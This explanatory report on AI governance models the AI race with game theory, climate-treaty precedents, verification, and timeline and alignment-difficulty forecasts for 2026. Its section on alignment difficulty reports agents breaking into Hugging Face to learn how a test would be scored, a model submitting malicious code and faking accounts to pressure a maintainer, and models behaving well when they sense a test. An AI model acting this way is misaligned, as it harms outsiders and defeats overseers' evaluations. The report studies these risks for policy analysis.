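Members could instead pay outsiders to join. The three members together gain 6 when a fourth state restrains itself, so they could cover its loss of 3 and still gain 3. But then each of the original three would do better to leave, since the treaty would survive without it. Payments are more stable when the payers would restrain themselves anyway, as rich countries would have with CFCs.

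Barrett's model treats all states as identical, which they are not, so its exact numbers mean little. It is more useful for showing which changes to a treaty would alter a government's decision.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes adding a penalty of this kind to climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits. They would charge a tariff of a few per cent on everything they import from countries outside the club. The threat of a tariff is more credible than a threat to resume polluting, because a small tariff usually benefits the countries that impose it.

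He tested the idea in a computer model of 15 regions, with 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | What it took to get members |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Tariff of about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | Tariff of about 5%, for over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Not all joined, even at 10% |

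In one example, the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25 and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a tariff of 4 per cent. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it could charge countries still outside, so the gain would shrink as those countries joined.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm a tariff does to an outsider stays the same, so many countries would rather pay the tariff. Nordhaus also ran the model starting with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, and the coalition collapsed every time.

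These results depend on the generous assumptions that governments act only on their national economic interest, that outsiders do not retaliate, and that members have changed trade law to permit the tariffs. A trade war could easily cost more than the club gains. Nordhaus warns of the danger to world trade and presents the club as an extended example rather than a finished proposal.

### Penalties, payments and substitutes for AI

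The voluntary AI accords of 2026 resemble the Paris Agreement because they are easy to join and let each participant decide how much to do. Experience with Paris suggests that such agreements can attract almost everyone and produce useful reports. It also suggests that the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much anyone will change, and that a powerful member can leave twice without much consequence.

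Losing access to advanced chips is an obvious candidate for a club penalty in AI. Few companies make these chips, so a club that included those companies' home countries could deny chips to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members denied CFCs to outsiders. The MIRI draft already relies on rewards and sanctions of this kind.

Nordhaus's results suggest that withholding chips from non-members would work better for enforcing modest limits than severe ones. A country might accept audits and waiting periods in return for chips. Under a halt, it would have to give up far more for a smaller reward, because members could not use their chips to train better models. The penalty is also weakest against China, which is building its own chip industry and could retaliate.

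A country close to the AI frontier would need much larger side payments than one with no prospect of leading. The Montreal Protocol's fund could stay small because it only had to help factories switch to a different chemical.

That switch is the hardest part of Montreal to copy. The nearest thing to a substitute for superintelligence is specialised AI, such as a system that designs drugs but cannot do AI research. MIRI's team would let such work continue. If specialised systems provided most of the benefits, restraint would mean giving up much less, and governments that want restraint could fund their development now. But companies sell general-purpose models because one model can do many jobs, and no set of specialised tools yet replaces them. Substitutes can also bring new dangers, as HFCs did.

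### Where AI differs

Agreement should be easier to reach on AI than on climate change because far fewer parties are involved. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can build the most advanced models. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if both gain from it, because each knows that the other will stop cooperating if it leaves. This advantage is temporary. Once developers elsewhere began to catch up, the two countries would have to recruit the rest of the world, and cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group.

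A country that kept building AI while its rivals stopped might also gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country that ignores a climate treaty saves money and still gets a slightly cooler planet, but it does not gain power over everyone else. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves full cooperation gets 18 instead of 15, so a penalty above 3 would keep it in. If leaving also brought an advantage worth 20, the penalty would have to exceed 23. Models of a race between two states include this incentive directly.

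Fear of losing control works in the opposite direction. A government that believed its own superintelligence would probably kill its citizens would want to hold back whatever others did, as rich countries would have done with CFCs. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore restrain them more than a stronger penalty would. But scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, while researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is. A country that held back would also still be exposed to a system built by somebody less worried.

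A climate treaty that includes most of the big emitters still achieves most of the benefit, because each country outside it adds only its own share of the damage. With superintelligence, one developer outside the agreement might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nordhaus did not model this kind of threshold, and he expects it to raise different problems for treaty design.

Finally, governments had decades to learn from their mistakes in protecting the atmosphere. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and negotiators took 18 years to move from Kyoto's approach to that of Paris. Montreal's members moved faster, agreeing to ban CFCs only three years after agreeing to halve them. If AI companies produce a significantly better model every six months, they will build six in three years.

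## When a state gains by holding back: models of the race

Supporters of a first-mover strategy often argue that a government has to race because its rival will race regardless. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test that argument. In Barrett's model of environmental treaties, states stayed out to save money. Models of the AI race usually have only two states, but they add a prize for the winner and a catastrophe that could harm both.

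### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In an AI race of this kind, each government would most like to race alone. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone.

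In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who expects the other not to help goes after a rabbit. The "trust dilemma" that Katzke and Futerman see in the AI race is a game of this type.

An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players race, so governments need some penalty or reward to make a promise of restraint believable. The assurance game has that equilibrium and a second one in which both hold back, so each government wants to keep its promise as long as it is confident that the other will. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between states as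 both games in 1978.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equally capable states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If either races, one of them builds superintelligence. The winner gets 100 and the loser −80, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case each gets −500. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time, for an average payoff of 10.

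With a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a lone racer gets 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, and its rival gets 0.95 × (−80) − 0.05 × 500 = −101. If both race and the risk is 10 per cent, each gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41. The table gives the same calculation for higher risks.

| Case | Risk with one racer | Risk with two | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
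| Low risk | 5% | 10% | 60 | 70 | −101 | −41 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Medium risk | 10% | 20% | 60 | 40 | −122 | −92 | Assurance game |
| High risk | 15% | 40% | 60 | 10 | −143 | −194 | Restraint is always best |

In the low-risk case, racing yields a state 10 more than restraint if its rival holds back and 60 more if its rival races. In the medium-risk case, racing yields 20 less than restraint if the rival holds back, but still yields more if the rival races. In the high-risk case, racing leaves a state worse off even if its rival is already racing.

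The game first changes when the risk from a lone racer passes 6.7 per cent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for this threshold. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, both compared with mutual restraint, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*). Here winning is 40 better than mutual restraint and catastrophe is 560 worse, so *k* is 14 and the threshold is 1/15. If *k* were 9, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

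The second change requires the other racer to add a lot of risk. If one racer creates a 15 per cent risk, two must create more than 30 per cent before holding back is better than joining in. Two independent risks of 15 per cent combine to only about 28 per cent, so the high-risk case also assumes that competition makes developers more careless.

### What each side thinks the other fears

With these payoffs, the two governments' beliefs about the danger matter more than their feelings about each other. They would still race in the low-risk case if they were on good terms, and would hold back in the high-risk case even if they were bitter enemies.

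In the medium-risk case, the two governments also need to know each other's beliefs. A government should hold back only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will. Suppose both expect the medium risks, but each thinks the other expects the low ones. Each then predicts that its rival will race, and races too. Both get a payoff of −92, although both would have kept an agreement to hold back.

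The payoff for losing does not affect when the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, but it does affect how confident each government must be that the other will hold back. If losing were worth −200 instead of −80, each would have to be 82 per cent sure, compared with only 11 per cent under Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates, giving less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets a payoff of *A*, while the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents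 the added danger.

If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, and mutual caution becomes a second equilibrium.

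For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20 per cent, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the game changes once *c* is above 24. If accelerating helped less and left the slower country a 40 per cent chance, the game would change once *c* was above 8.

Under these assumptions, a state never does better by holding back when its rival accelerates. One fast developer is enough to cause the full harm, so a second loses nothing more by speeding up. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their simplifications, along with identical payoffs and complete information.

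In a longer version, the countries earn income from ordinary AI progress in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the gain is 24, the cost is 10, and each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable only if it earns a country at least 14 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10 per cent, an extra 1.6 is enough. Long timelines therefore make restraint easier, but a cautious country probably would not earn more than one that sped up alone. The requirement is weaker if both countries threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach. Mutual caution then only has to earn more than mutual acceleration, provided AGI is unlikely in any given round.

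Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will keep accelerating if both think the rewards of being first exceed the risks. Even if both come to think the risks are greater, they will need ways to share information and verify commitments.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which one state can be ahead and catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. A state can pause to make its AI safe, or race and accept a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, which vary widely.

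The model has four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. Trust is an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses out of fear while the state behind it races, hoping to overtake it.

The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states. It shows how large *C* must be for each result.

| Assumptions | Both race | Assurance game | Both pause, whatever the other does |
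|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, outcome fairly predictable | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the first row, a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good would make a mutual pause stable, but each government would need to trust the other. Subversion requires a clear leader. If one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the other first-row assumptions hold, the leader pauses and the state behind races when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Both pause when *C* is above that range.

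Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if it thinks losing control would be costly enough. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and new AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, as signs that governments increasingly think so. These show concern but not willingness to give up a lead, and the White House's aim of dominance suggests it is unwilling to. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still put the benefits of racing first.

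The pause in this model is also milder than MIRI's halt. In the formulas, somebody builds safe superintelligence even when both states pause, so the result supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban lasting decades. The RAND model has the same feature. One side still loses a slower race, so fear of losing tempts both sides to cheat. In the worked example, a state that keeps the agreement can lose only if its rival breaks it.

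Roussel and colleagues also argue that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. Their formulas don't quite represent this doubt, because in them one state always wins. The formulas show only that racing is less attractive when a head start predicts the winner less reliably.

### What verification, a lead and payments change

**Verification.** In the low-risk case of the worked example, suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a lone racer early enough for its rival to join the race. The racer gets −41 if caught and 70 if not, so racing is worth 70 − 111*d* on average. Restraint, which is worth 60, is better once *d* is above 9 per cent. In the medium-risk case, a 50 per cent chance of detection reduces the confidence each government needs from 60 per cent to 15 per cent.

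Using a different set of assumed payoffs, the economist Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a detection chance of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. That level of deterrence does not guarantee safety, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

Inspections must also detect cheating early enough to leave time to respond. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. In Gan's main example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it started two years in. Inspections must therefore become more intensive as the pause continues, and eventually they cost more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's numbers, that happens after about 19 months of a planned 36-month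 pause. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile until about month 32, after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. The second halt under Plan A would last about five years, compared with three in Gan's example.

Extreme danger can weaken deterrence. In the high-risk case, a government that caught its rival racing would do better to stay out (−143) than to race too (−194). A rival that feared catastrophe less could therefore cheat without expecting a response. Gan finds the same problem when a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The problem lasts until safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

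Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop permanently but are each unsure whether the other is rational. When detection is faster, a company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so both may wait. But once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

Suppose one state has a larger lead and would win 90 per cent of the time if both raced. In the low-risk case, the weaker state gets −106 by racing against the leader and −101 by holding back, so it holds back and the leader races alone. In the medium-risk case, the weaker state holds back whatever the leader does. The leader then gets 60 by holding back and 40 by racing, so both hold back. A larger lead helps only if the leader already fears the technology enough. This calculation leaves out the chance that the weaker state will turn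 to sabotage or war.

An agreement between two nearly equal states may be easier to reach but harder to keep. In Gan's example, a rival that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

In the low-risk case, each state is 10 short of preferring restraint. If one made a side payment of 11 to the other to hold back, the recipient would have 71 and keep the agreement, but the payer would have 49 and a stronger reason to race. The states would need a shared benefit, such as access to jointly developed medical AI, that is worth more than 10 to each and that both would lose if either cheated.

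Payments are more useful when governments disagree about the danger. If one government expects the high risks and the other expects the low ones, the first holds back and the second races. The first could pay the second between 10 and 50 to hold back, and both would then prefer to keep the agreement.

### How well the models fit the world

A leader's interests can differ from their country's. A president who faces an election in two years may value a visible victory more than the country's long-term interests would justify. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing, which would make winning quickly worth much more to them. In the medium-risk case, raising the value of winning from 100 to just over 122 brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

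Governments may also misjudge what their rivals want. A reader of the KU Leuven essay argues that China mainly wants cheap AI throughout its industry and is not racing to superintelligence. If so, an American government in the medium-risk case would lose 20 by racing alone, and might provoke China into racing too.

Companies compete within each country too, and they may not respond to the same dangers as their governments. In one scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies and 75 per cent with three. Full coordination lowers it to 6 per cent, but development then takes 69 months, compared with 18 when three companies race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though each expects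 achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

A government could therefore sign an agreement abroad and still fail to restrain its own industry. But competition doesn't always rule out restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, always racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, pacing is also an equilibrium, and at high risk all-out racing no longer is. Pacing becomes harder if companies can hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten that delay.

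The payoffs are also guesses, and small changes to them can change the result. In the low-risk case, setting the loss from a catastrophe at just over 700 instead of 500 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Nobody can measure these values well enough to say which game the United States and China are in.

The claim that racing is always the rational choice fails in these models under assumptions that many people in the field would accept. Across the models, a greater shared danger usually makes restraint more attractive, whether the players are states or companies. But mutual racing often remains an equilibrium even when both sides would be better off holding back, so convincing each government of the danger may not be enough. The models' exact thresholds deserve little trust. A government that doesn't know which game it is in has good reason to invest in verification,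 which can deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma and reassure both sides in an assurance game.

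## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All five AI cases are ways to gain time, either for alignment research or for defenders to prepare. They differ in how much time they need and who has to cooperate to get it.

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Pacing | Restricted release of Mythos Preview | First-mover strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state | No superintelligence until researchers can align it | Aligned superintelligence around 2040, with power balanced between countries | Powerful AI whose safety measures keep up with its abilities | Defence stays ahead of attack | The United States or a group of democracies sets the terms |
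| Who must act | The United States and China, then nearly every state | The United States and China, then others with AI or chip industries | Leading AI companies, then Congress | Leading developers and owners of vulnerable software | The US government, perhaps with allies |
| Time needed | Possibly decades | About ten years | One or two years | Months for each new capability | A lead of one or two years |
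| Alignment difficulty assumed | Very hard | Hard, but soluble in about a decade | Moderate | Low enough for the developer to trust its own model | Low enough to solve within the lead |
| What somebody must verify | Chips, training runs and research | Chips and the work that data centres do | Which models researchers use, and when | That no developer releases or leaks a dangerous model early | That rivals are not getting chips or secrets |
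| Worst failure | A secret project succeeds, or the treaty collapses into a race | Officials approve a system that only looks aligned | The delays are too short and a misaligned AI takes over the research | Attackers get the capability first, or the model itself is misaligned | War, loss of control or dictatorship |
| Closest precedent | Non-Proliferation Treaty: supports inspections, but only South Africa dismantled bombs it had built | US–Soviet missile treaties: support verified limits, but inspections took decades to develop | Paris Agreement: weakens the case for voluntary pledges | Atomic monopoly: weakens it, because spies shortened the lead | Atomic monopoly: weakens it, because the lead did not make the rival give way |

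The Montreal Protocol, the most successful of the precedents, is missing from the last row. It worked largely because industry could make a substitute for CFCs, and none of the five AI routes has an equivalent.

Supporters of longer delays generally think alignment is harder. But every route that ends in superintelligence requires someone to judge that a system is safe, and nobody has a tested method for this. A longer delay gives researchers more time to find one, but they may not succeed.

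### A grid of timelines and alignment difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares its three strategies on a grid. One axis is the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The other is alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, alignment needs only existing techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. At levels 4 to 7, techniques that are still experimental would work. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

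The table condenses their preferences. Cooperative Development and Global Moratorium correspond roughly to coordination and a moratorium, while Strategic Advantage is a first-mover strategy.

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or Global Moratorium if only about three years remain | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
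| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard (8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Martin and colleagues treat Cooperative Development as the default because it concentrates power least and is the easiest to change later. But it needs time for legislators to write rules and for a whole society to adopt protective technologies, whereas one attacker can act as soon as a weapon works. Martin and colleagues prefer it when more than 20 years are available, even if alignment is very hard, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI and a campaign for a moratorium could use up its political support too soon.

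Strategic Advantage suits shorter timelines because a single project can make decisions quickly and keep dangerous systems from spreading. It can also devote as many resources as it chooses to alignment, which helps if alignment is moderately difficult. The strategy suits long timelines less well because starting a race only brings the danger sooner.

If alignment is very hard, it does not matter who wins, because any winner would build a system that turns against people. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race" and see a moratorium as the only good answer unless there is plenty of time. They also prefer a moratorium when powerful AI is only about three years away, even if alignment is easy, because society would have too little time to prepare for misuse and conflict between states.

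### Two assumptions behind the grid

Martin and colleagues compare the strategies by assuming that all three are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. They think, however, that Cooperative Development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest, although a moratorium would be the safest if it worked. The grid therefore shows which strategy would be best if governments carried it out, not which one a campaigner should back.

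The grid also treats alignment difficulty as known, but a government choosing a strategy can only estimate how likely each level of difficulty is. Even a modest chance of very hard alignment could then favour a moratorium. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and the delay from a moratorium as a loss of 5, and that going ahead ends in catastrophe only if alignment is very hard. A moratorium that was certain to hold would then be the better choice whenever the chance of very hard alignment was above 5 per cent. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at MIRI put the danger far higher, and expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction.

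This argument is weaker if the moratorium might fail. Suppose a failed attempt causes the same delay and then ends in the same race. The moratorium is then worth trying only if the chance of very hard alignment, multiplied by the chance that the moratorium holds, is above 5 per cent. If it has a one-in-five chance of holding, the chance of very hard alignment must be above 25 per cent. Martin and colleagues think a failed moratorium could be worse than none, because it might slow careful developers the most, and that would raise the threshold further. The argument is sound, but a small chance of very hard alignment is enough only if governments have a fair chance of making a moratorium last.

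### How much time is left?

Forecasts from 2026 put the world at opposite ends of the grid. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May, asking when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

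The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are in the grid's last column, where Martin and colleagues prefer Cooperative Development however hard alignment is. But the experts also gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 if it happens this century. That implies roughly a 20 per cent chance overall, which is too high for a government to ignore.

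Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

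The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, also brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

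The groups forecast different events. AI could automate AI research years before a commercial product beats professionals in every occupation. But that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 years, because Lifland and colleagues expect the second event to follow the first quickly.

The two groups have erred in opposite directions. The institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per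 cent. Forecasts also shift with recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

### What the acceleration data show

The institute finished its survey before the two main pieces of evidence for short timelines appeared. One was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. This was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Before the estimate came out, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

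METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be easier to speed up than other research.

The other evidence is OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses results for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate.

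Loss may be falling faster for reasons other than AI speeding up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after struggling for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it already had to train several larger models in quick succession. If this is right, the acceleration should fade, whereas it should continue or grow if AI is speeding up its own development. Loss figures from 2027 could help to separate the two explanations.

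Anthropic's acceleration may have a similar cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of notes begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering and depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Anthropic's models had one similar speed-up, in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

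Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the idea that the training method matters. On most of its measures, progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The training explanation fits the public scores well, but METR also saw internal evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

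Even if AI is already speeding up research, superintelligence may not follow quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, which leads to more research progress and so better AI. The loop accelerates by itself only if each step is strong enough. Davidson became much more confident that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks it "could still go either way" because a shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress.

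### How hard is alignment proving to be?

Developers' tests and incidents in 2026 make the easiest levels of the scale look unlikely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the company would score a test. In another test, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Both companies already use much more than basic RLHF, which Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton describe as a temporary fix, according to Field.

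The evidence does not show whether alignment is moderately difficult or very hard. When AISI replayed its scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said in separate questioning that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, as one would expect if developers can fix such problems one by one. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave better only when they think they are being watched.

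Christiano raised the same problem in his lectures, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). AI systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, so a well-aligned model and a model that hides its aims could produce the same good results. This makes the upper half of the scale hard to measure, because a dangerous system is most likely to look safe at those levels.

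Expert opinion doesn't settle how hard alignment is either. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI will find a solution as it improves. That would put the difficulty of alignment between moderate and very hard. Anthropic's chief science officer refers to "our uncertainties about alignment" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), while MIRI's researchers are confident that present methods would fail.

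### Where that puts the present

If Christiano and the AI Futures Project are right about timing, the world is in the moderate or very hard row of the grid's first column. Martin and colleagues prefer a moratorium in the very hard row and either a moratorium or Strategic Advantage in the moderate one. Strategic Advantage looks weaker in December 2026 than their grid suggests, because the American lead over China is only a few months. If the institute's experts are right, Cooperative Development is best in every row.

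The disagreement about timelines therefore matters at least as much as the one about alignment. Someone sure that powerful AI is 25 years away can choose a strategy without knowing how hard alignment is, but someone who expects it in 2027 cannot. The evidence from late 2026 favours shorter timelines than the institute's survey does, but it comes mainly from two companies and has other plausible explanations. It justifies preparing for the cases in the first column, but not taking measures that would do serious harm if timelines turned out to be long.

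### Which changes of course stay possible

A government this uncertain has good reason to choose a strategy it can change, and coordination leaves the most room for change. Once officials have the power to make a company wait 60 days before using a new model, they can extend the wait to a year or block the model altogether. A pacing law could become a national moratorium in this way, using the same regulator and evaluators. An international halt would also need China's participation and a system for tracking chips.

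A race is much harder to leave, because it destroys trust between the two sides. A country that had put all its work into one national project would also have nothing to fall back on if the project's AI turned out to be misaligned.

Martin and colleagues think governments could move from a moratorium back to coordination, but not to Strategic Advantage. A planned move into a race may be infeasible, but if the treaty collapsed, governments could end up in a race none of them chose.

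The chance to tighten coordination may not last. Christiano argues that if companies build very powerful AI before they can protect it, China could steal the system or the methods behind it. American companies would then be afraid to slow down even if their models were becoming dangerous. He wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets, and said "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Lifland and colleagues propose a similar order, with an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement second.

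Martin and colleagues suggest that governments could agree in advance on events that would start a moratorium, such as AI becoming able to automate AI research or a misaligned AI deliberately killing somebody. Governments would then not have to negotiate the moratorium during an emergency, but they would still have to agree that the event had happened.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard that can be. One of its thresholds is "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI doubles the pace of overall progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from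 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A treaty would need an independent body to decide when a threshold has been crossed, since a developer has a reason to decide late.

### Measures that serve several routes

Some measures are useful whichever strategy a government eventually chooses, while others help one strategy and damage another. The table gives a rough judgement of five measures.

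| Measure | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Pacing | Head start for defenders | First-mover strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Research on verification | Helps | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps if the leader later seeks a treaty |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a leader willing to pause |
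| Wider American lead over China | Probably hurts | Probably hurts | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Publishing new algorithms | Hurts | Helps | Mixed | Hurts | Hurts |

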